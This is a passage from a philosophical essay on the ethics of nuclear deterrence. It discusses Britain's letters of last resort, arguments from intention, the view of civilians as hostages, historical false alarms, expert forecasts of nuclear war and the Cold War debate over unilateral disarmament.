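Britain has a similar arrangement. When it introduced its Polaris missile submarines in the 1960s, the government had to consider that a surprise attack might kill everyone who could order retaliation. The submarines therefore had to be able to fire without fresh orders, according to the historian Peter Hennessy, whose account Arms Control Wonk (2007) summarises. Each new prime minister now handwrites a "letter of last resort" to the commanders of the four missile submarines. Each submarine carries an identical copy in a safe inside another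 safe, Forces News reports, and the commander opens it only if an attack seems to have destroyed the country and killed its leaders. The commander can listen for broadcasts but cannot transmit. The most famous sign of disaster, according to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2026), is the silence of BBC Radio 4 on long wave.

By most accounts, the prime minister can order retaliation, forbid it, leave the decision to the commander or put the submarine under the command of an ally such as the United States or Australia. This list is unofficial, and Pashby reports in *Command options for PMs' apocalypse letters to nuke sub captains not held* that the Ministry of Defence says it has no information on the options. James Callaghan, prime minister from 1976 to 1979, is the only former prime minister to have said which option he favoured, according to the Prindle Institute's *The Letters of Last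 Resort and MAD Ethics*. He said he would have retaliated, reluctantly and as a last resort, and would have regretted it if he had survived.

Suppose a prime minister writes a letter telling the commander not to fire if she is dead or out of reach, and has also resolved never to order a launch while she is alive. She does not intend to kill anyone, whatever happens. But her crews don't know this, and they have trained to launch and would do so if she told them to.

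She is in the same position as the bluffing leader McMahan imagined, whose officers had the forbidden intention although he did not. Dworkin replied that such officers intend only to obey orders, not to retaliate. But a hired killer waiting for a telephone call intends to kill if the call comes, and he cannot excuse himself by saying that he only means to do as he is told. Dworkin's better answer is that wrongs differ in gravity, so an opponent of deterrence can condemn the bluff and still think it much less bad than a threat the leader means to carry out.

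The Catholic writer Brian Wicker used an example of Anscombe's to examine the crews' intentions. A man is pumping water into the cistern of a house where Nazis are planning genocide, and somebody has poisoned the water. In these circumstances, moving his arm, working the pump, refilling the cistern and poisoning the household are one action under four descriptions. Wicker's *An Epitaph for the Cold War* (1991) applies this to a Polaris submarine on patrol. A defender of the deterrent had argued that, by sending the submarine out, the government was intentionally maintaining a military posture to deter aggression. Wicker agreed, but said that the government was also getting ready to fire. He thought that if Moscow was on the target list, a fuller account of the action might have to mention destroying Moscow, even if the commander had never seen the list.

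In the pump example, however, the man at the pump does not know about the poison, and the blame belongs to whoever put it there. A commander who knew nothing about his targets might likewise have some excuse, though he would still know what his missiles could do to a city. The officials who chose the targets would have no excuse. A senior naval officer whose work Wicker reviewed held that a captain had an "unarguable moral need" to know the government's general targeting policy. Wicker asked whether the ordinary sailors, without whom the captain could not fire, had the same right.

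The letters also show that what happens may depend little on the current leader's state of mind. Nobody can replace a letter while a submarine is on patrol. Naval Gazing reports that when Tony Blair took office in 1997, one submarine had recently left port with John Major's letter on board. If an attack had destroyed the government that week, the commander would have opened instructions from Major, who had just lost the election.

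Michael Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, considered a similar case where a computer launches the missiles automatically after an attack. He thought the people who designed the program, and the leaders who ordered it, would still have intended the retaliation, because they had planned and organised it. The same reasoning applies to the target lists and launch drills that every prime minister inherits. *The Bomber Will Always Get Through* (2024), from the defence blog Thin Pinstriped Line, calls the letters arguably far less important than people assume, which seems right for this question. If the targets include civilians, a bluffing prime minister's country still has a plan to kill them. She has secretly blocked it, but her successor can unblock it by writing a different letter.

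She could try to spare the crews as well by announcing that Britain would never fire. Michael Quinlan, a British civil servant who had spent much of his career at the Ministry of Defence, argued in *The Ethics of Nuclear Deterrence* (1987) that this would not work for long. He was criticising the American Catholic bishops, whom he took to be tolerating possession while condemning virtually all use. "Either the preparation is bogus or the renunciation is insincere," he wrote. Thousands of people would have to choose targets and rehearse launches for an attack they had resolved never to carry out, and many might conclude that they were living a lie and resign. The government would also have to hope that its enemies never believed the announcement.

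### Aiming only at military targets

Quinlan therefore thought that a defender of possession had to show that some use of the weapons could be right. The American Protestant theologian Paul Ramsey had been trying to show this since the early 1960s. Providence (2019) credits two of his books, *War and the Christian Conscience* and *The Just War*, with starting the modern revival of just war thinking.

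Ramsey accepted that it is wrong to threaten what it would be wrong to do, if threatening means intending to do it. He therefore ruled out any plan to attack cities as such. But he thought a country could deter its enemies without one, because even a nuclear war against purely military targets would kill enormous numbers of people living nearby. Since the attacker would not be aiming at them, their deaths might be permissible under the doctrine of double effect. Political Theology's *The Nuclear Revolution and the Bellum Contra Bellum Justum* reports that he held that an attacker could, in theory, permissibly level a whole city if the target was legitimate and the civilian deaths were incidental to destroying it.

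Walzer objected that the civilian deaths would probably not deter anyone unless they were out of all proportion to the value of the target, and double effect forbids disproportionate harm. Ramsey replied that "the threat of something disproportionate is not always a disproportionate threat". He meant that we should compare the deaths a strike causes with the value of the missile base it destroys, but compare the threat of those deaths with the value of world peace. Walzer thought that this removed any limit on how many people a state might threaten to kill, provided that it did not aim at them.

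Walzer also objected that Ramsey relied on civilian deaths he claimed not to intend. If a war against military targets would kill hardly any civilians, the threat of it would not deter in the way Ramsey needed, so Walzer thought it misleading to call the deaths collateral.

The crews in Ramsey's account would fire at the missile base even if nobody lived near it, so civilian deaths are not part of their aim. This may answer the charge that they intend to kill civilians, but it does not answer the separate objection, made in the argument from hostages, that the policy depends on civilians being in danger.

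Quinlan tried not to rely on civilian deaths for deterrence. He ruled out attacks intended to destroy populations, even in reprisal, and asked what lesser damage would stop an aggressor. He suggested that Westerners could easily imagine an attack that spared most of their cities but left them too busy rebuilding to fight abroad. A totalitarian state might tolerate more damage, but an attack that disrupted its economy, weakened its political control or reduced its capacity for conquest might still be enough.

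Such an attack would probably kill very large numbers of civilians, and Quinlan had to say whether that could be proportionate. He argued that nearly everyone would accept a hundred unintended deaths to stop a tyrant's aggression but would reject a hundred million. The limit must be somewhere in between, and a state could build a force able to do about that much damage in the worst case. He thought the limit might run to many millions, since most people believe that defeating Hitler was worth a comparable number of deaths.

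But even if there is a limit, a strike within it may not be frightening enough to deter anyone. Anthony Kenny, in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985), agreed that the nuclear powers could deter with only a fraction of their arsenals, but asked whether a country could morally carry out any threat strong enough to deter. Quinlan said only that nobody had shown this to be impossible. That may answer the claim that all possession must be wrong, but a government that wanted to justify its own arsenal would need figures. Quinlan admitted that Western planners had often worked without keeping all his criteria closely in mind.

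He also accepted that fear of the unintended deaths might help to deter the enemy, but denied that this made the policy wrong. His position here is stronger than Ramsey's because, if he is right about the military and political damage, his deterrent would work without the civilian deaths, and the enemy's fear of them would only add to its effect.

In *Double Effect*, a paper in New Blackfriars, Wicker (2009) replied to an example that Quinlan had suggested. A man driving down the motorway kills flies on his windscreen as a side effect of his driving. Wicker supposed that a friend has asked the driver to collect some flies for research, that the law forbids killing bees, and that both men know there are bees about. The driver cannot carry out the request without killing bees as well, so Wicker argued that killing them is part of what he is doing and that he cannot limit his intention to the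 flies.

The flies stand for enemy combatants and the bees for innocent people. Wicker's military example was an order to explode a nuclear weapon at the Soviet naval headquarters near Murmansk. The submarine commander could not obey an order to "kill only enemy combatants", and any order the commander could obey would include killing the families living within range. Wicker admitted that if the driver had a net that kept out most of the bees, the few that got through would be genuine side effects. He knew of no equivalent for nuclear weapons, and thought that accurate targeting was not nearly good enough.

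Wicker's conclusion depends on an unusual definition. He calls an effect "direct" if the person who causes it is answerable for it, and a "side effect" if the person is not. Defenders of double effect normally say that people are answerable for side effects too, which is why they require the harm to be proportionate. If knowing that an act will kill people were enough to make their deaths part of the act, bombing a munitions factory beside a housing estate would be murder, which even Anscombe denied. Still, a large nuclear explosion at a port town is closer to the bombing of Hiroshima, which she called murder, than to a raid on a factory. Quinlan died in February 2009, before he could reply to Wicker.

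Since then, the case for a military-only deterrent has depended more on engineering. In *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*, Sagan (2023) compares an early Polaris missile with the recent American B61-12 bomb. The Polaris carried a 600-kiloton warhead, and half the time it would have exploded more than a mile from its target. The B61-12 should land within 100 feet of its target at least half the time, and its crew can set it to about 2 per cent of the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Used against an isolated bunker, such a weapon might be something like Wicker's net.

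Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, proposes that nuclear states base deterrence on threats to the enemy's armed forces and leaders rather than on the mass killing of civilians, because dictators may care little about their people but do care about their own power and lives. He would forbid using nuclear weapons against any target that conventional weapons could destroy, and require the lowest possible yield against the few buried or hardened targets that remain. He would also have states threaten nuclear use only in response to a nuclear attack, and work in good faith towards disarmament. He accepts that threatening leaders may make them fear a surprise attack on themselves.

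Sagan's remaining rule, never to attack civilians even in reprisal, closes a loophole. In 2013 the United States promised not to intentionally target civilians, but some American strategists still rely on the doctrine of belligerent reprisal, under which a country may attack enemy civilians if the enemy has attacked its own. A government that kept this option as a settled plan would have the conditional intention that the argument condemns. Sagan wants Washington to renounce such reprisals explicitly. Opposition to targeting civilians extends beyond critics of the arsenal. *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting* (Payne, 2023), by a former Pentagon official who worries about Russian and Chinese nuclear expansion, calls the practice a dangerous anachronism.

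One critic told Sagan privately that his rule about yields would weaken deterrence by reducing collateral damage. Sagan replied that damage a government uses for deterrence is not collateral. His reply suggests a test of whether a government is relying on civilian deaths, as Ramsey did, or would manage without them, as Quinlan hoped. If a smaller warhead would destroy the same target, but planners keep the larger one because it would kill more people nearby, they are relying on those deaths.

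### Weapons without a plan

Dworkin also considered what he called mere possession, in which a state keeps the same arsenal but forms no intention about whether to use it, and lets everyone know that it has no definite plans. The American strategist Bernard Brodie thought the weapons would still deter. "Their being there is quite enough," he wrote, in a passage Walzer quotes. Ramsey similarly said that however sincerely a country declares it will strike only military forces, its enemy can never be certain what it would do in the fury of war.

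A leader who has not decided what to do after an attack has no settled intention to kill anyone, so the argument from intention does not, strictly speaking, apply. Quinlan thought that a deterrent always involves some reference to future use, but he agreed that it need not involve a firm intention, only a refusal to rule use out.

Dworkin still called mere possession problematic to the extent that the state leaves retaliation open, because the risk that it will fire is lower than with ordinary deterrence but higher than with a bluff. Walzer objected more strongly, writing that a person can own a rifle without planning to shoot anyone innocent, but the bomb exists to kill whole populations and deters only because it can. He held people responsible for the threats they live by, even unspoken ones. Both men are right to object, but neither objection is really about intention. Being willing to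 consider a massacre is bad, and may be reckless, but it is different from having decided to commit one.

It is also difficult in practice to hold the weapons without planning how to use them. Quinlan pointed out that an arsenal needs constant maintenance, training, exercises and operational planning to be usable, and a submarine crew has to aim its missiles somewhere. A state might limit its planning to a few purely military options and leave the rest undecided. But if it did no planning at all, it would gradually lose the ability to retaliate, and perhaps the weapons would no longer be usable in any serious sense.

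A country that could build nuclear weapons quickly but has none can more plausibly deny that it intends to kill civilians. Japan is the usual example, since it has tonnes of separated plutonium and a long-standing policy against making bombs. An enemy has to take that ability into account, but there are no warheads to aim and nobody has orders to launch one. Unlike a warhead, the plutonium and the country's rockets may also have genuine civilian purposes.

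An argument against possessing nuclear weapons does not apply directly to a country that has plutonium but no weapons, though it could apply indirectly. If the government has firmly decided to build a city-destroying arsenal whenever a serious threat appears, it intends to do something wrong in that situation, and under the Wrongful Intentions Principle, that intention is also wrong. If the government has decided nothing, or keeps the plutonium only to generate electricity, it has no such intention.

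It is uncertain whether the ability to build nuclear weapons would deter as well as an arsenal does. The strategist Thomas Schelling argued that in a world without nuclear weapons, any crisis would start a race to rebuild them, and the winner would use the first bomb without facing retaliation. Sagan replies that countries with strong conventional forces could still retaliate. But Quinlan doubted that a future Hitler who was losing a war would accept defeat without building and using some bombs.

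### Whether any existing arsenal escapes

A state can possess nuclear weapons without intending to kill civilians. The clearest case would be a state that kept a small force of accurate, low-yield weapons for isolated military targets, had sincerely renounced reprisals against cities, and did not rely on the prospect of civilian deaths to deter anyone. An undecided government might also lack that intention, at least while its weapons remained usable.

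No state is known to have an arsenal of the first kind. The United States comes closest in its stated policy, and if its promise not to target civilians is sincere, someone who accepts the doctrine of double effect could hold that its planners do not intend the deaths they foresee. But its war plans go well beyond isolated bunkers, and it would have to explain how that promise fits with its option of reprisal and the millions of deaths expected. Even unintended deaths would have to be proportionate, and Quinlan himself thought that hundreds of millions of deaths never could be.

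Britain's position is harder to defend. During the Cold War its government spoke of targeting "key aspects of Soviet state power". That need not mean population centres, but Wicker pointed out that missiles from British submarines might well have hit Moscow. Sagan doubts that Russian and Chinese war plans comply with the laws of war. Dworkin's version of possession without a plan requires a state to make clear that it has no plans. Israel does not meet this requirement, because it says nothing about its weapons and so leaves its neighbours free to assume the worst.

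## The argument that deterrence uses whole populations as hostages

A government that has not decided whether it would use its nuclear weapons may not intend to kill anyone, but its neighbours' cities are still within range, and it is safer because the neighbours worry about those cities. According to the argument from hostages, this already wrongs the people who live there. The leader's private intentions, and what she would do after an attack, do not settle the matter, because the objection is to how her government treats these people now.

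Supporters of deterrence have used the word "hostage" too. *Conflicting Conceptions of Deterrence* (Shue 1985) cites a 1973 exchange in Foreign Affairs in which the physicist Wolfgang Panofsky wrote about "the mutual hostage relationship between America and Russia". In a 1985 paper in the journal Ethics, the philosopher Steven Lee objected morally to deterrence as a form of hostage-holding.

### Ramsey's babies

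The best-known illustration comes from Paul Ramsey and is quoted in Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Ramsey imagines a Labor Day weekend when nobody is killed or hurt on American roads, because every driver has discovered a baby tied to the front bumper of his car and is driving with extraordinary care. Ramsey thought this "no way to regulate traffic even if it succeeds in regulating it perfectly", because it uses innocent lives merely to restrain the drivers.

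| On the road | Under nuclear deterrence |
|---|---|
| The drivers | Governments that might start a war |
| The babies | The civilians those governments would not want to lose |
| The bumper | The range of the other side's missiles |
| Careful driving | Not attacking |
| A crash | An attack, followed by retaliation |
| Whoever tied the babies on | The rival government |

The drivers in Ramsey's example have no accidents, so if he is right, deterrence would be wrong even if it kept the peace forever. A defender of deterrence therefore cannot answer him by pointing out that it has kept the peace.

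The comparison is inexact in two ways. First, no traffic authority governs nuclear rivals, so each driver has in effect tied a baby to the other's car. Second, a crash would kill a baby without anyone having chosen to kill it, whereas missiles kill people only if somebody launches them or has arranged for a machine to do so. Walzer made this second point against Ramsey, who had called the babies the direct object of attack. Deterrence is worse than the traffic scheme in this respect, because it needs people who are ready to kill deliberately.

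### Hostages who lead normal lives

Ramsey was relying on a principle that most people associate with Kant, that nobody may use other people merely as a means of controlling someone else. This principle is too broad. A motorist in thick fog who follows a lorry's tail lights is using the driver without asking him, but does not wrong him. Ramsey's babies have a much stronger complaint, since they have been tied up, terrified and put in danger. People living under nuclear deterrence are also in danger, but they are not tied up and most are not terrified.

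Walzer based his reply on this. He agreed that deterrence turns American and Russian civilians into mere means of preventing war, but said it does so without restraining them in any way. He thought the babies were more like the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. Those passengers had lost their freedom, whereas the populations of the superpowers were "hostages who lead normal lives", and he concluded that nobody could condemn deterrence for anything it did to them.

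The psychoanalyst Erich Fromm predicted in 1960 that living under constant threat would make people frightened, hostile and callous, and would eventually turn them into barbarians. Walzer knew of no evidence for this, and thought people were no more barbarous than they had been in 1945. McMahan did count people with psychological damage among the present victims of deterrence, along with people made poorer by government spending on weapons. But he thought the main victims were the people who would die if the policy failed.

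Walzer may well be right about daily life, but people can be hostages without being confined or upset. Suppose a man phones a banker and says his partner is aiming a rifle at the banker's daughter in the school yard and will shoot her unless the banker opens the vault. The banker opens it, the partner packs up his rifle, and the girl has an ordinary afternoon without ever hearing about the threat. Most people would still say the two men did something terrible to her, not only to her father.

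If there had been no partner and no rifle, the father would have much the same grievance, but it is hard to say how the men would have wronged the girl, beyond using her in a lie. The danger therefore seems to matter more than confinement or fear. Both versions fit a narrower principle, that it is wrong to put innocent people in danger of serious harm to control what someone else does. This covers people who can move freely and do not know that anyone is threatening them.

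The narrower principle also has a sensible implication for McMahan's bluffing leader, whose case was a problem for the argument from intention. He puts nobody in danger, so he does not hold the enemy's civilians hostage in the sense that matters. A real prime minister could not be so sure that her bluff endangered nobody, since her successor might not be bluffing.

A critic could say that the argument from hostages is now the same as the argument from risk. But although Dworkin's two missile defence systems might expose the same residents to the same chance of death, only the one aimed at cities relies on their exposure. If only the chance of death matters, this difference is irrelevant and the argument from hostages adds nothing. Someone who agrees with Anscombe that harming people as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect will think that the residents have a further complaint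 against the system aimed at them.

The seriousness of the complaint must still depend partly on the danger. The man with the rifle might have fired within minutes, while most people in Moscow and New York have lived their whole lives under deterrence without being harmed by it.

Walzer did not think his reply made deterrence innocent. He compared deterrence to a state trying to prevent murder by threatening to kill the family and friends of every murderer. He wrote that such a policy would be immoral even if the police never killed anybody and hated the idea of doing so. He thought the wrong lay in the commitment to murder, which is the argument from intention again. But he also thought a permanent supreme emergency might make the nuclear threat defensible.

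But his example supports the argument from hostages at least as well. Suppose the police chief has not decided whether he would carry out the threat. He is then no longer committed to murder, but the families can still object that the state is using their lives as security for a relative's good behaviour. It does not seem to answer their objection that they go to work and to the cinema as usual.

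### Who has agreed to be threatened

People who agree to be put in danger, as bodyguards do, usually have less to complain about. The citizens of a nuclear-armed democracy come closest to having agreed, since they vote for governments that keep the weapons and know that other countries will target them in return. But voting to threaten foreigners is different from agreeing that foreigners may threaten you, and people who voted against the arsenal are threatened along with everyone else in their cities. Nor can an American election show that the people of Moscow agreed to be threatened by American weapons.

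In a 1984 essay, Kavka tried to defend deterrence without appealing to consent. He suggested that Soviet civilians were partly responsible for their government's conduct and so partly liable to the threat of attack. Shue "utterly" rejected this, writing that most Soviet civilians had "no power and no voice at all". He thought that hardly any of them bore even slight responsibility for the policies of a dictatorship, and that very few bore enough to be justly put at risk of death.

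Kavka's suggestion also has the awkward consequence that voters in a democracy are more liable than the subjects of a dictator, because they have more say in what their government does. The Soviet Union would then have had a better excuse for threatening New York than the United States had for threatening Moscow.

Children have no say under either system. The theologian John Bennett, whom Walzer quotes, asked how a nation could live with its conscience knowing that it was preparing to kill twenty million children. A parent can sometimes accept a danger for a child, such as a risky operation, but only because the child is likely to be better off. A defender of deterrence might similarly argue that whole populations would agree to be hostages if asked, because the arrangement makes them safer.

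Whether deterrence makes a population safer depends on the population. Lackey (1986), in *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of Kenny's book, imagines a country that can cut its chance of suffering a nuclear attack from 90 per cent to 10 per cent only by building a machine that is certain to retaliate. The country will never strike first, and the retaliation would not kill many more people than an attack on a country without the machine. Lackey says many people would consider it permissible to build the machine.

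The country's own citizens would surely agree to the machine. The people on the other side have much less reason to agree, because it adds to their danger and only their own rulers can keep it from firing.

Mutual deterrence is easier to defend, because each population is protected as well as threatened. People in both countries might prefer it to a world in which only their rival had nuclear weapons, but they would have less reason to prefer it to one in which neither country did. Walzer thought mutual disarmament clearly better, but pointed out that it required the two countries to work closely together, whereas either could choose deterrence alone. That may excuse a government that cannot get its rival to cooperate, but it hardly shows that the rival's children would consent to being threatened.

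People in countries with no part in the rivalry have not agreed to anything either. Dworkin observed that even someone with a very broad idea of collective guilt would have to count them as noncombatants, though fallout or a nuclear winter might kill them. But they are not hostages, because an American threat to retaliate against the Soviet Union would have deterred Soviet leaders just as well if nobody had lived in Brazil. Brazilians are more like pedestrians on Ramsey's road. Their complaint is that others are endangering them without their consent, which is the argument from risk.

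### Rules for persons and rules for governments

Another objection is that it is a mistake to judge public policy by principles made for individual conduct. Two people dealing face to face can usually avoid using anyone, but a government has to choose among policies that all expose somebody to harm, so perhaps it should choose the one with the best results.

Lackey draws a distinction that helps explain the appeal of this. In what he calls agent-centred ethics, the important thing about murder is that each person should choose not to be a murderer, while in world-centred ethics it is that there should be as few murders as possible. Someone who takes the world-centred view will compare the risks of deterrence with those of the alternatives and give little weight to anyone's intentions. Lackey admits that he is far from able to refute the agent-centred view. But it seems to suit private citizens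 better than officials, whose job is to keep people alive rather than to avoid personal wrongdoing.

Yet Ramsey's traffic scheme and Walzer's plan to threaten murderers' families are both public policies. Officials would run them for the public good, but hardly anyone would vote for either, however many lives it saved. So a policy can evidently wrong the people it uses, just as a person can.

It is more plausible that nuclear deterrence is different because so much is at stake. Walzer raised this doubt about his own example. Road deaths and ordinary murders do not threaten a country's liberty or survival, while advocates of deterrence say it prevents both foreign domination and nuclear destruction. Kavka thought it unreasonable to treat the duty not to impose serious risks on innocent people as having no exceptions, and said only an "extreme Kantian" would do so.

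If Kavka is right, the hostages have a complaint, but a large enough danger can outweigh it. The same would be true if a private person were threatening them, so governments get no special exemption. But anyone who uses the hostage argument to show that deterrence is wrong must also ask what would happen if a country gave it up.

### City targets and military targets

The argument is strongest against a government that aims its nuclear weapons at cities. Such a government endangers the residents because it expects their rulers to care about them, and most of the residents have neither agreed to this nor done anything to deserve it. Defenders of the policy can reply that the danger is small or that the alternative is worse. The residents still have a complaint, though these may be good reasons to override it.

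If a government aims only at military forces, whether the argument applies depends on what deters its enemy. Henry Kissinger once compared limited nuclear war to war at sea, where no one lives. A deterrent that worked like that would have no hostages, but Walzer remarked that Kissinger was imagining such a war in Europe. If Quinlan was right that an aggressor would be deterred by losing its military and political power, the families living near its bases would be in danger without being hostages. They could still object that the harm to them was disproportionate, and Tollefsen thinks it always would be, because of the radiation and the damage to the land and to future generations.

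Ramsey's own proposal does not easily avoid this objection, since he expected the unintended deaths of people near military targets to help deter the enemy. His plan is closer to a town council leaving a nursery school on a dangerous bend because drivers slow down for it than to tying babies to bumpers. If the council refused a free crash barrier for fear that drivers would speed up again, it would be using the children to slow traffic. A government that rejects smaller warheads because they would spare too many people nearby is likewise using those people to deter its enemy.

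Shue scorned the hope that the United States could build "the most moral offensive nuclear weapons that money can buy". He cited studies showing that careful targeting makes little difference, and Robert Jervis's argument that each superpower can destroy the other whatever its policy. But the ability to destroy a population does not make it a hostage. The United States could destroy Toronto, but the people of Toronto are not its hostages, because Washington does not use the danger to control the Canadian government.

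The hostage argument depends on whether the planners are counting on the enemy's fear for its cities. Walzer thought they were, because in his view it was the prospect of "ultimate horror" if a limited war got out of control that would stop the Soviet Union from invading Western Europe. Lackey mentions an American policy from the 1970s that seems to support him. The war plans put Soviet population centres on "strategic withhold", which exempted them from attack at least in the early stages of a nuclear war. This would have saved lives if the war had stopped there, but it would also have preserved the threat to the cities, much as a kidnapper keeps his hostages alive so that he still has something to threaten.

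## The argument from the risk of accident and war

A government that aims its nuclear weapons only at remote silos, and has no wish to hold civilians hostage, could still start a nuclear war by mistake. The argument from risk is that exposing people to this danger without their consent is enough to make possession wrong, whatever anyone intends.

A leader might retaliate after a false alarm before anyone noticed the error, a conventional war between two countries might become nuclear, or somebody might launch without proper authority. The likelihood of an unauthorised launch is hard to judge because governments keep their launch procedures secret. Daniel Ellsberg, who worked on American nuclear war plans around 1960, said that President Eisenhower had secretly given some military commanders the power to use nuclear weapons, and he later argued that such delegation still goes on. A contributor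 to Leiter Reports' *What’s wrong with this analysis, if anything?* (2026) thinks that Ellsberg's testimony remains valuable despite its age because outsiders have so little other evidence.

### Three false alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the American missile-warning centre in Colorado showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Data for a simulated attack had got into the live warning system. Fighter aircraft and the president's airborne command post took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and the alert ended after about six minutes.

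The most famous false alarm came on 26 September 1983, less than four weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. A new Soviet satellite system signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Its sensors had picked up sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, and told his superiors that the alarm was false. He could not have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what the Soviet leaders would have done if he had reported an attack.

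In January 1995, Russian radar operators saw a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast that looked like a missile from an American submarine. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights. Norway had told the Russian government about the launch weeks before, but the message had not reached the radar crews. President Boris Yeltsin had his nuclear briefcase open before it became clear that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Some specialists doubt that he was close to ordering a nuclear strike.

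A defender of deterrence can say that all three alarms ended as they should have. That is fair for 1979, when officers had a second set of instruments to check, but less convincing for 1983, when so much depended on one man's judgement about a system he had reason to distrust. In *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, McMahan called false alarms disturbingly frequent and thought that an accidental nuclear war would most likely start with a mistaken retaliation.

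The risk of war from false alarms depends on how likely each one is to lead to a launch, as well as on how many there are. If a serious alarm happens once in ten years and one in a hundred leads to a launch, the risk from this source is 0.1 per cent a year. If one in ten does, the risk is 1 per cent a year. The historical record gives some idea of how often alarms happen, but very little idea of how often one would lead to a launch, because none has.

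### How a small risk accumulates

If the chance of nuclear war in any one year is p, the chance of getting through the year without one is 1 − p. The chance of getting through n such years is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one war is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

Open Nuclear Network's *Atomic Horizons* explains the idea with the example of a frequent flyer who has a 1 per cent chance of a long delay on each flight. Under the formula, her chance of at least one long delay in 100 flights is 63 per cent.

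| Chance of nuclear war each year | Chance of at least one in 50 years | Chance of none in 77 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | about 5% | about 93% |
| 0.5% | about 22% | about 68% |
| 1% | about 39% | about 46% |

There has been no nuclear war in the 77 years since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first bomb and became the second nuclear power. This record is evidence against very high estimates of the annual risk, though people often take it as evidence that deterrence is safe. If the risk were 5 per cent a year, the chance of getting this far without a war would have been only 2 per cent. At 1 per cent a year it would have been nearly half, so the record is little help in distinguishing a risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent.

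The formula also assumes that the risk is the same every year and that what happens in one year does not affect the next. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* objects that human affairs are more like loaded dice, since one throw can change the odds on another. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Washington and Moscow set up a direct line so that their leaders could communicate in an emergency. A risk that never reaches zero does not make war inevitable, although campaigners have sometimes argued that it does. If the risk were 1 per cent this year and governments halved it every year, the chance of a nuclear war ever happening would be less than 2 per cent.

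### What forecasters estimate

The most thorough recent estimates come from *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 110 experts on nuclear policy and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The median expert put the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least 10 million people before 2045 at 5 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. A sample of the American public gave a median of 10 per cent. Over about twenty years, these estimates work out at roughly 0.25, 0.05 and 0.5 per cent a year.

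The experts and superforecasters spent a median of nine hours on two questionnaires and wrote a median of about 4,200 words of explanation. Williams and colleagues also list earlier surveys, which are hard to compare because they asked about different events.

| Year | Who answered | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 11 nuclear experts | Use of nuclear weapons in combat by 2047 | 29% |
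| 2005 | 79 security experts | A nuclear attack within ten years | 20% |
| 2022 | 12 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 8% |
| 2022 | 88 superforecasters | The same | 4% |
| 2024 | 110 experts | Nuclear weapons kill at least 10 million people before 2045 | 5% |
| 2024 | 41 superforecasters | The same | 1% |

It is difficult to say who is right. The ten years covered by the 2005 survey passed without a nuclear attack, but people who put the chance at 20 per cent would also have expected that. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that events soon settled, and nobody has a track record of forecasting nuclear wars. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025), a pilot study, compared forecasters with experts partly because the size of their disagreement gives some indication of how uncertain the forecasts are. A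 fivefold gap between two well-informed groups suggests that the forecasts are very uncertain. The 2024 survey also had very few participants from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East, where several of the most likely wars would start.

The participants seem to have been much more afraid of what governments might do during a war than of an accident. The median participant thought that fighting between Russia and NATO would triple the risk of a nuclear catastrophe, and the median expert thought that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it. An accidental detonation, the danger Pope Francis mentioned when he condemned possession, would be terrible for the people nearby, but it would not have changed the median forecast.

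These forecasts predate the end of New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of Russia and the United States. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and let each inspect the other's bases. The inspections stopped in 2020, Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026 without a successor. The more worried participants in the 2024 survey had already mentioned the weakening of arms control, so their forecasts may partly account for the treaty's end.

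### The wars that deterrence prevents

Defenders of nuclear deterrence reply that giving up the weapons would be dangerous too. Two world wars began in the 31 years before August 1945, and none has begun since. If the fear of nuclear war is the reason, then deterrence has saved tens of millions of lives, and any estimate of its dangers has to take that into account.

Suppose that a nuclear war would kill 1 billion people and a conventional war between great powers would kill 50 million. Possession would then have to prevent twenty conventional wars for each nuclear war it added to avoid increasing the expected number of deaths. If it adds 0.25 percentage points to the annual chance of nuclear war, the experts' figure, it has to prevent one great-power war every twenty years. If it adds only 0.05 points, the superforecasters' figure, preventing one every hundred years would be enough.

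Europe's history makes it plausible that a great-power war would occur every hundred years. One every twenty years is roughly the rate between 1914 and 1945, and a defender of deterrence who assumes that rate would have to argue that it would have continued for the rest of the twentieth century without nuclear weapons. Whether deterrence passes the test may therefore depend on which group of forecasters is right.

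The result also depends on the assumed death tolls. The forecasts covered any nuclear war that killed at least 10 million people, and a war at the bottom of that range would be less deadly than the conventional war in the example. One country's arsenal also accounts for only part of the risk, since its rivals would still have theirs if it disarmed. The Second World War killed about 80 million people, and if the next world war killed as many, possession would need to prevent only twelve or thirteen wars of that size. All of this assumes that nuclear weapons have kept the peace, which some political scientists doubt. They give more credit to trade, alliances or the memory of 1945.

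Some people defend nuclear deterrence by describing how terrible a modern conventional war would be. McMahan objected that if such a war would be nearly as bad as a nuclear war, the prospect of it should deter aggressors nearly as well, so nuclear weapons are not needed to deter them. But leaders went to war in 1939 even though they remembered the First World War.

### The dispute over unilateral disarmament

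During the Cold War, philosophers who judged policies by their consequences argued about whether the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Douglas Lackey published the best-known calculation in 1982 and summarised it in *Immoral Risks* (Lackey 1985). He estimated that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would probably kill at least fifteen times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. If the aim is to save lives, deterrence is the better policy only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as an attack on a disarmed United States would be. If that attack had a 15 per cent chance of happening, deterrence would have to keep the chance of a two-sided war below 1 per cent, and Lackey did not believe it was that effective.

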